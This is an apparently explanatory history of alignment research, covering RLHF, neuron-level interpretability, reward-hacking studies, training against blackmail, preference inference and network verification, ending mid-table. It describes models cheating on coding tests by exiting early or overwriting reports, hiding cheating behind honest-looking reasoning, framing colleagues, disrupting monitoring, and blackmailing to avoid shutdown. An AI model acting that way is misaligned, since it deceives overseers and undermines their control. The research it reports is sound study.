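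They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from these pairs with the same formula as in 2017. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to increase the following quantity on another 31,000 prompts:

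$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability before this last step. If an answer has become 1,000 times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the deduction is about 0.7 points. This makes the model less likely to drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, the same problem as in Pong. The deduction has the same form as the penalty for side effects in *Concrete Problems*, with the earlier model as the baseline.

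The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, the contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%). The first and last steps together took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

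Contractors who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so the comparison was fair in these respects. But the preferred model was not always safe. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, about as many when the prompt did not, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic text. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could do harm.

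InstructGPT also learned from the contractors' habits. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward modesty about what one knows.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback," OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, described earlier alignment research as "rather abstract" and cited MIRI's theoretical results as one example. It presented quick feedback on which techniques worked as the main advantage of working with a real product. The paper conceded that this work did not face the problems that arise only with systems smarter than people, which MIRI's agenda was designed to address. Because its training method, RLHF, was commercially valuable, critics also charged that RLHF had sped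 up AI development.

No theory of preferences could have predicted that a small model would beat one with over 100 times as many parameters. The formula describes how to learn from comparisons, but the size of the effect depends on what GPT-3 had already learned from the web, which nobody could work out without training it.

### What individual neurons do

Ouyang and colleagues could check whether InstructGPT's answers were true but not whether they were honest, because they could not compare an answer with what the model "believed". Interpretability researchers are trying to make that comparison possible.

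A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and every layer adds to these numbers. Most of the neurons researchers study are in these layers. A neuron responds to the text so far with some strength, multiplies its own fixed set of numbers by that strength, and adds the result to the list. Researchers can therefore study both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds, hoping in each case to find a concept that a person can name.

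A good match between a neuron and a concept may be a coincidence, so researchers also intervene in the network. They can switch a neuron off and check whether the model loses the expected ability. They can also artificially activate a feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that doing this changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

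*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that common interpretability methods, even some that rely on interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

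For several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the individual neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to break up the activity of many neurons into features that are easier to interpret.

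*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) revised this view by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, one neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection appears in its output. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron responds doesn't mention John.

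They tested three objections to studying neurons:

- **Neurons mix unrelated concepts.** A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **Concepts change form from layer to layer.** Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** This turned out to be true, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

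Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations using neurons needed no more units than explanations using features from sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, if their positive and negative responses count separately. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and says the exact percentage depends on the cutoff. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so they don't measure how much neurons have changed.

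Explaining a whole model would still be an enormous job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off, for each piece of text, all but the most active 8% or so of the neurons they were testing, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an independent researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase that small. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

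The practical results so far are useful but modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had an AI agent or a simple search program choose neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Their most worrying finding was that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested the model only by asking it questions could easily miss this.

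Arora and colleagues trace the idea that concepts don't have to correspond to single neurons to a 1986 paper by Paul Smolensky. Only trained networks could show how far the idea holds, and researchers' reading of the evidence changed within three years. Interpretability's methods owe little to agent foundations, but it shares Soares and Fallenstein's aim of explaining why a system works. They hoped to have the explanation before anyone built the system, whereas interpretability researchers look for it afterwards.

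Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor models by reading it may catch less.

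### Whether cheating spreads

*Concrete Problems* describes an office-cleaning robot that cheats by switching off its camera. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns this kind of cheating can begin to misbehave in other ways.

Researchers trained a language model on programming tasks that rewarded it when its code passed tests, but the tests had loopholes. The model's program could stop before the tests ran and report success, return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer, or overwrite the test report with "passed". The researchers had described these tricks either in the model's instructions or in invented articles and blog posts added to its earlier training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

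Outsiders can't repeat this experiment with Anthropic's own models and training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed. When the instructions described the tricks, they also told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway. The table gives the misalignment rates of five of the trained models.

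| Model | How it knew the tricks | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | Invented documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Invented documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

These figures support Anthropic's result only in part. The rates are high on one or two tests and low on the others, and some of the most misaligned runs are in the three rows with instructions. The larger Olmo model, when trained on documents, was clearly more misaligned with the loopholes open than with them closed. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker, because it became somewhat misaligned even without loopholes. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from documents alone. The documents also made two of the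 four models more misaligned before they had cheated at all, which Anthropic had not seen, so cheating can't be the whole explanation.

Golechha and colleagues also sometimes added a penalty like InstructGPT's, which keeps a model close to its earlier version. They found, without looking for it, that a model trained with this penalty could learn to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Anyone who checked the model by reading its reasoning would have been misled.

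A later experiment makes it more likely that cheating contributes to misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat. The rise nearly disappeared when the training prompts described cheating as acceptable. The researchers then tried to get the same effect by training a model on documents to believe that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model held to this belief even in a debate, but still became misaligned.

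A theorist in 2016 could have predicted the cheating, since an agent that maximises its reward will use any loophole it finds. The same theory doesn't explain why the agent would later frame a colleague in a test that has no effect on its reward, or why permission to cheat would make a difference when the reward for cheating stays the same. Both results depend on how trained networks generalise from one situation to another, which researchers could discover only by training them.

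### Training a model to give its reasons

In 2015, Soares and his co-authors showed why a robot with a job to finish would disable its off switch. Ten years later, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In one example, a Claude model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". Soares and his co-authors had found the same argument without an experiment.

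Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated where the behaviour came from and how to train it away. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had left a gap when the model acted on its own. In those situations, the model seemed to treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and to act as AIs often do in science fiction. For instance, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, an effect that a theory of utility-maximising agents does not account for.

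They then compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The rates in the table are averages over three scenarios, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
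| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More data of this kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in almost the same situation as the test, did surprisingly little. Examples that also gave good reasons did much more. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios like the test, even though the model doesn't face the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without this step the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit, where training on scenarios like the test had not helped.

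In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted when they continued training with reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why any of their methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also do not think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Seven months later, Lindsey was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported on the methods that had generalized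 best and also found that the obvious method generalized badly.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to mitigate ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used, and they outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But the agents needed an existing benchmark for each failure to measure their progress.

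New failures keep turning up that nobody had a test for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. By then, Claude and other AIs had also used cyber exploits against real people and computer systems. After investigating its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

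## Probabilistic programming and the inference of human preferences, 2013 to 2026

RLHF learns from people's choices between two answers and assumes that people usually pick the one they prefer and that any mistakes are random. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing they could stop, and a system that learned only from those choices would infer that they want to smoke. Shortly before RLHF, a few researchers tried to deal with this by writing explicit models of how people make mistakes, mainly using probabilistic programming.

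### Working backwards from a choice

Each run of a probabilistic program simulates one possible course of events, and a general algorithm works backwards from observed events to their probable causes.

Suppose a woman walks past a café at lunchtime and eats at the donut shop next door. Perhaps she prefers donuts. But she may also prefer the café and wrongly believe that it is closed, or prefer the café and give in to the smell of donuts. In the following pseudocode, `flip(p)` comes out true with probability `p`:

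```
prefers_cafe  = flip(0.6)
thinks_closed = flip(1/6)
gives_in      = flip(0.4)

if not prefers_cafe:     p = 0.9
else if thinks_closed:   p = 0.9
else if gives_in:        p = 0.6
else:                    p = 0.1

walks_past = flip(p)
observe(walks_past)
return prefers_cafe
```

The first three lines contain the designer's assumptions about the woman. The next four give the chance that she walks past the café in each case, and the designer uses `observe` to tell the algorithm that she did.

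The simplest algorithm runs the program many times and throws away every run that contradicts the observation. In 1,000 runs, the woman walks past the café about 600 times, and she prefers it in about 240 of those runs, so the program returns a probability of 40%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without sampling, by dividing each product in the table below by their total, 0.6.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of walking past | Product | After |
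|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers donuts | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Prefers the café but thinks it is closed | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Prefers the café but gives in | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Prefers the café, knows it is open and can resist | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5% |

A designer who left out ignorance and temptation would have to put all 60% of the café's supporters in the last row. The program would then be 86% sure that the woman prefers donuts.

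The next day the donut shop is shut and she eats at the café. Suppose the chance of this is 25% if she prefers donuts (there are other places to eat), 10% if she thinks the café is closed, and 90% in the other two cases. The four probabilities become 38%, 4%, 46% and 12%. Ignorance is now very unlikely, temptation is the most likely explanation, and the program gives a 62% probability that she prefers the café.

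The designer can add another explanation without touching the inference algorithm, but has to think of the explanations and make up the numbers.

### DARPA's programme

Most of the money for these tools came from people who were not thinking about AI safety. In March 2013, DARPA (2013) announced a programme on probabilistic programming, complaining that every new use of machine learning took "a Herculean effort", even from a team of experts. DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* sets out a three-phase, 46-month schedule ending in 2017. Its five objectives include shorter code, lower costs and less need for expertise, and none of them concerns safety.

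One contract under the programme, with Charles River Analytics, was worth over $5.7 million, more than the roughly $5 million that all 32 research projects shared in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round.

Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist, led Stanford's part of the programme from November 2013 to August 2018. His final report to DARPA, *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Goodman, 2019), describes what it produced, including WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language built on JavaScript. WebPPL became popular for modelling human thought and analysing data, and safety researchers could use it too.

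### Agents who give in to temptation

Owain Evans of Oxford received one of the 2015 grants to infer what people want from imperfect choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote such a model in WebPPL. Their simulated agents walk around a small grid of streets with two donut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. An agent chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

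$$e^{\alpha \, EU(a)}$$

where $EU(a)$ is the utility the agent expects from the action. If $\alpha$ is zero, the agent acts at random, and the larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably it takes the best action. RLHF's formula for comparing two clips has the same form.

Evans and colleagues then added two systematic errors to the model of the agent. An agent can have false beliefs, for instance about which restaurants are open. It can also discount the future inconsistently, by dividing the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures its impatience. With $k = 1$ and a step of one day, such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

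With the same formula, an agent can give in to temptation. Suppose the café is worth 10 to an agent, a donut shop on the way there is worth 6, and $k$ is 1. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the café four. The donuts are worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the café 10/5, or 2, so the agent sets out for the café. At the donut shop's door, the donuts are worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth only 5, so the agent goes into the donut shop.

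A "naive" agent does not predict this, because it assumes it will later weigh the options as it does now. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own weakness. If a five-step detour avoids the donut shop, the agent takes it, because the café is still worth 10/6, or about 1.7, by that route. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would find the detour puzzling.

To infer preferences, the program tries many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of agent, and calculates how well each explains the agent's path. In one test, an agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as an accident.

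A probability of 0.59 is hardly a firm conclusion, and it would be higher if the designer considered very random behaviour less likely. Evans and colleagues also showed such paths to people and asked them to rate explanations. People rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one, as the model would suggest. This is reasonable evidence that the model captures how people judge simple situations. The study did not test whether those judgements are right, since the agents on the grid had no real preferences to compare them with.

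### A game with one informed player

Evans's program learns from people who take no notice of it, but in practice people who know that a robot is learning from them can help it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases its account of alignment on this possibility. Stuart Russell's 2015 grant funded the work.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt the reward function it infers. First, a robot that watches someone make their morning coffee may adopt the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. It would be better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try.

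They therefore defined alignment as a game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a quantity $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of $\theta$ and updates them as it watches the human act. Both do better if the robot finds out what the human wants, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being instructed to.

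One of their examples shows why efficient behaviour can be bad teaching. A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The robot sees which items the person made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that $\theta$ is above a half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the pair is worth only 1, but the robot can take this as a sign that the person hardly cares which they get. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 on their own choice and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

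This works only if the robot understands the signal. The best pair of strategies depends on the human and robot agreeing on it perfectly beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a real robot could not count on this.

Researchers now often call games of this kind assistance games. Their main attraction for safety is that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them correct it. The same four researchers made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose the living-room robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because of the dog. Acting immediately is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and leaves its off switch alone, an owner who knows what they want will stop the plan only if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on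 average.

The robot in MIRI's 2015 paper disabled its shutdown button because it was certain of its goal. Uncertainty about the goal removes that motive, but only while the uncertainty lasts and if the owner judges well. If the robot's list of possible rewards leaves out the true one, it can become confident in a wrong answer and stop deferring to its owner. Soares and his co-authors had already raised a similar objection to agents that learn their goals.

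### Certificates and proofs

Even a good model of people is of little use if the computer draws the wrong inferences from it. Two other projects from the 2015 round worked on this problem.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on the accuracy of the calculation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of his proposal, exact methods were too slow for complex problems, while most faster methods had no guarantee on the size of their errors. Ermon wanted fast methods with "certificates" of accuracy, similar to those in formal verification.

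One of his techniques estimates a huge count by repeated random halving. Suppose a self-driving car's program must count the possible traffic situations that end in a collision, and there are too many to list. The program adds a random condition that about half of all situations satisfy, then another, and checks each time whether any collisions remain. If they disappear after about ten conditions, there were roughly $2^{10}$, or 1,024, of them. Repeating this with new conditions gives an estimate that is very probably within a known factor of the true count. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists four papers by Ermon's group on such methods for probabilistic inference. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the calculation, so it would hold even if the program were wrong about why the woman walked past the café.

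Alex Aiken, also at Stanford, wanted to prove that the software itself had no mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* records a $100,813 grant to write several standard inference algorithms with machine-checked proofs that they obey the laws of probability. Aiken argued that testing alone would miss many errors, because AI software often seems to work reasonably well even when part of it is wrong.

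Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, put much the same argument into practice. Their system, Certigrad, trains models that combine neural networks with random variables. To do so, it estimates the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change each parameter $\theta$. Selsam and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that

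$$E[\text{estimated gradient}] = \nabla_\theta \, E[\text{cost}]$$

In other words, single estimates may be off, but they are right on average.

They illustrated the method with a small function, $\log(1 + e^x)$. A programmer writes its gradient as $1/(1 + e^x)$. When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean reduces the problem to showing that $1/(1 + e^x)$ equals $e^x/(1 + e^x)$. That equation is false, and its right-hand side is the correct gradient. Both formulas give one half at $x = 0$, so a test at that point would have missed the mistake. Proving Certigrad correct exposed two errors in a short piece of code.

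In a test on a small model, Certigrad took only 7% longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the training data. The proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and it does not cover the separate library that multiplies matrices. It also does not show that minimising the loss function is a good idea.

Aiken's project probably led to Certigrad. The Certigrad paper acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute without naming the grantee, and Percy Liang, one of its authors, had his own grant from the institute. Liang's project was about systems that recognise unfamiliar inputs, so Aiken's is a much better match. But Aiken had promised to verify algorithms for probabilistic inference, while the one verified in Certigrad was for training. If Certigrad did grow out of Aiken's project, the project moved towards deep learning within two years.

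### Slow inference and wrong models of people

Throwing away runs that don't fit works when the only observation is one lunch. But if a program has to match 20 observations that each had a 60% chance, only about one run in 27,000 is kept. Better algorithms start from a run that fits and change it a little at a time, but many of them reran the whole program after every change. Goodman's group made WebPPL store the results of earlier steps, which made each change 20 to 100 times faster on several common models.

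They also tried amortised inference, which uses past inferences to speed up new ones. In the café example, a designer could simulate a million lunches and train a neural network to estimate the woman's preference from her choices. Training is slow, but afterwards the network produces an estimate almost immediately. In one computer graphics application, networks that guided a program's random choices produced good results up to ten times faster.

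JavaScript was badly suited to the large array calculations that neural networks need, so Goodman's group worked with Uber's AI laboratory on a new language, Pyro, which runs on the deep learning library PyTorch. A designer can still write a readable model in Pyro, but its inference may rely on a neural network that nobody can read.

Assistance games also required a lot of computation. To find the best strategies, the 2016 method had to consider every way of assigning an action to each possible preference. With 3 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, such assignments at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human already knows their own preference. The computer can then work out the human's action for each preference separately,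 which takes 30 checks in this example. Their method also no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational, but someone still has to specify how the human behaves.

Faster computers do not resolve this harder objection. In Evans's formula, $\alpha$ and the utilities appear only as a product. If a designer reverses the sign of both, the formula describes someone who reliably picks the option they like least, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour, so no number of observed choices can distinguish the two. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their biases. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

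The usual reply is that people understand one another, so they must share assumptions that a designer could write down. Evans and colleagues' survey supports this for choices about donuts and cafés. The reply is less convincing for choices that people themselves find hard to interpret, such as somebody's decision to stay in a job, and those choices may matter more.

RLHF mostly avoids the problem instead of solving it. People compare finished answers, so impatience and false beliefs about restaurants are less likely to distort the inference. But if people consistently prefer flattering or confident answers, the formula treats flattery or confidence as what they want.

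### Where the researchers went

Several people from this tradition moved to work on language models. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who created WebPPL with Goodman, founded Ought, a non-profit that studied how to break hard questions into steps a person can check. Ought then built Elicit, a tool that uses language models to find and summarise research papers, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Evans co-wrote a 2021 benchmark that measures whether language models repeat common misconceptions.

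Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, came from the same group of researchers. He had held one of the 2015 grants, for work on program synthesis, and in 2018 he, Goodman and others published a WebPPL tool that helps scientists choose the most informative experiment. His career shows that a researcher could move from probabilistic programming to deep learning, but it doesn't show that RLHF drew on WebPPL, since the formula they share is much older than both.

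### Language models as authors of the program

Language models have since removed part of the old bottleneck by writing the probabilistic program themselves. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues gave a language model a short story about a sports contest. The model picked out factors that might matter, such as strength or tiredness, and wrote a program for that story. An inference algorithm then used the program to draw conclusions, which matched people's judgements better than the language model's own answers did, even when the language model reasoned step by step. In the café example, such a system might include a food allergy that the designer had overlooked. It could also produce a plausible but wrong explanation, though a person could read the program and object to it.

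Tan Zhi-Xuan has continued the work on inferring goals from imperfect plans. In a 2020 paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled people as planning only a few steps ahead, so their program could infer a goal even when someone failed to reach it. A 2024 system also inferred goals from instructions. If someone in a game of locked doors asks for "the red key", the program makes a plan for each possible goal, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction under each plan. In the researchers' tests, this assistant was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, then a leading model, used alone.

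In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. They say an AI system should be aligned with standards that suit its role, like those a good doctor or assistant follows, instead of with preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards.

The most ambitious successor to this work is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Bengio helped to create deep learning, but his proposal relies on the same Bayesian reasoning as the café program. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Neural networks would do the inference, as in Goodman's amortised methods. The system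 is supposed to have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

One proposed use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a 0.1% risk of serious harm under one theory, which has a probability of 90%, and a 20% risk under another, which has a probability of 10%. If the limit is 1%, a system that uses only the more probable theory would allow the action, while one that averages over both would calculate a risk of about 2.1% and block it.

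The calculation is only as good as the networks that supply the theories and probabilities, and Ermon's certificates do not extend to networks of that size. Somebody also has to define "serious harm", which is again the problem of writing a specification. And a user could still pursue a goal through a system that has none, by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve it and carrying out each answer.

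## Formal verification: from small networks to AI-written proofs, 2017 to 2026

Certigrad's proof covers the software that trains a network, but not what the network does afterwards. Since 2017, researchers have also proved facts about trained networks, mostly small ones. The fact they prove most often is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the network's answer. If $f(x)$ is the class that the network assigns to input $x$, the network is robust at $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ if

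$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

For a picture, $x_i$ is the brightness of one pixel, so every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. Testing cannot establish that the property holds for every such change, because there are too many to try. If just 100 pixels can each get one step lighter, get one step darker or stay the same, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ versions of the picture, and a proof has to cover all of them at once.

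### Two neurons by hand

Take a tiny network that controls the brakes of the living-room robot. It receives two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the robot brakes if the output $y$ is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are ReLUs, a common type that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With readings of 1 and 0.5, $h_1$ is 1.5 and $h_2$ is 0.5, so $y$ is 1 and the robot brakes.

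Now suppose the sensors are slightly inaccurate. The simplest proof method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest value each quantity could have, one layer at a time.

| Quantity | Readings off by up to 0.1 | Readings off by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| $h_1$ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
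| $y$ | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

If the readings are off by at most 0.1, $y$ is at least 0.6, which proves that the robot always brakes. For errors of up to 0.3, the method shows only that $y$ is at least −0.2, which does not settle whether the robot always brakes. An output of −0.2 is impossible because it would require $x_1$ to be 0.7 in one neuron and 1.3 in the other, but interval bounds do not account for both neurons receiving the same $x_1$.

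The usual remedy is to split the problem into cases. If $x_1$ is between 0.7 and 1, then $h_1$ is at least 0.9 and $h_2$ is at most 0.8, so $y$ is at least 0.1. If $x_1$ is between 1 and 1.3, then $h_1$ is at least 1.2 and $h_2$ is at most 1.1, so $y$ is at least 0.1 and the robot brakes in both cases.

A verifier can also split the problem into cases by whether a neuron is active. If $h_2$ is zero, $y$ equals $h_1$ and is at least 0.9. If $h_2$ is positive, $y$ equals $2x_2$ and is at least 0.4, which is the exact minimum. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have $2^{300}$ cases, a 91-digit number.

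### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The first well-known success came in 2017, when Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill (who also worked on Certigrad) and others published Reluplex. It adapts a standard algorithm for linear constraints so that it considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to. The researchers tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One specification was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This covers a whole range of situations, so it is more useful to an engineer than robustness around a single input. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

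These networks are now easy to verify. Verification researchers have held an annual competition since 2020, and in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu in less than two minutes per question. The tools proved the specification in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The table compares ACAS Xu with two harder sets of questions.

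| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
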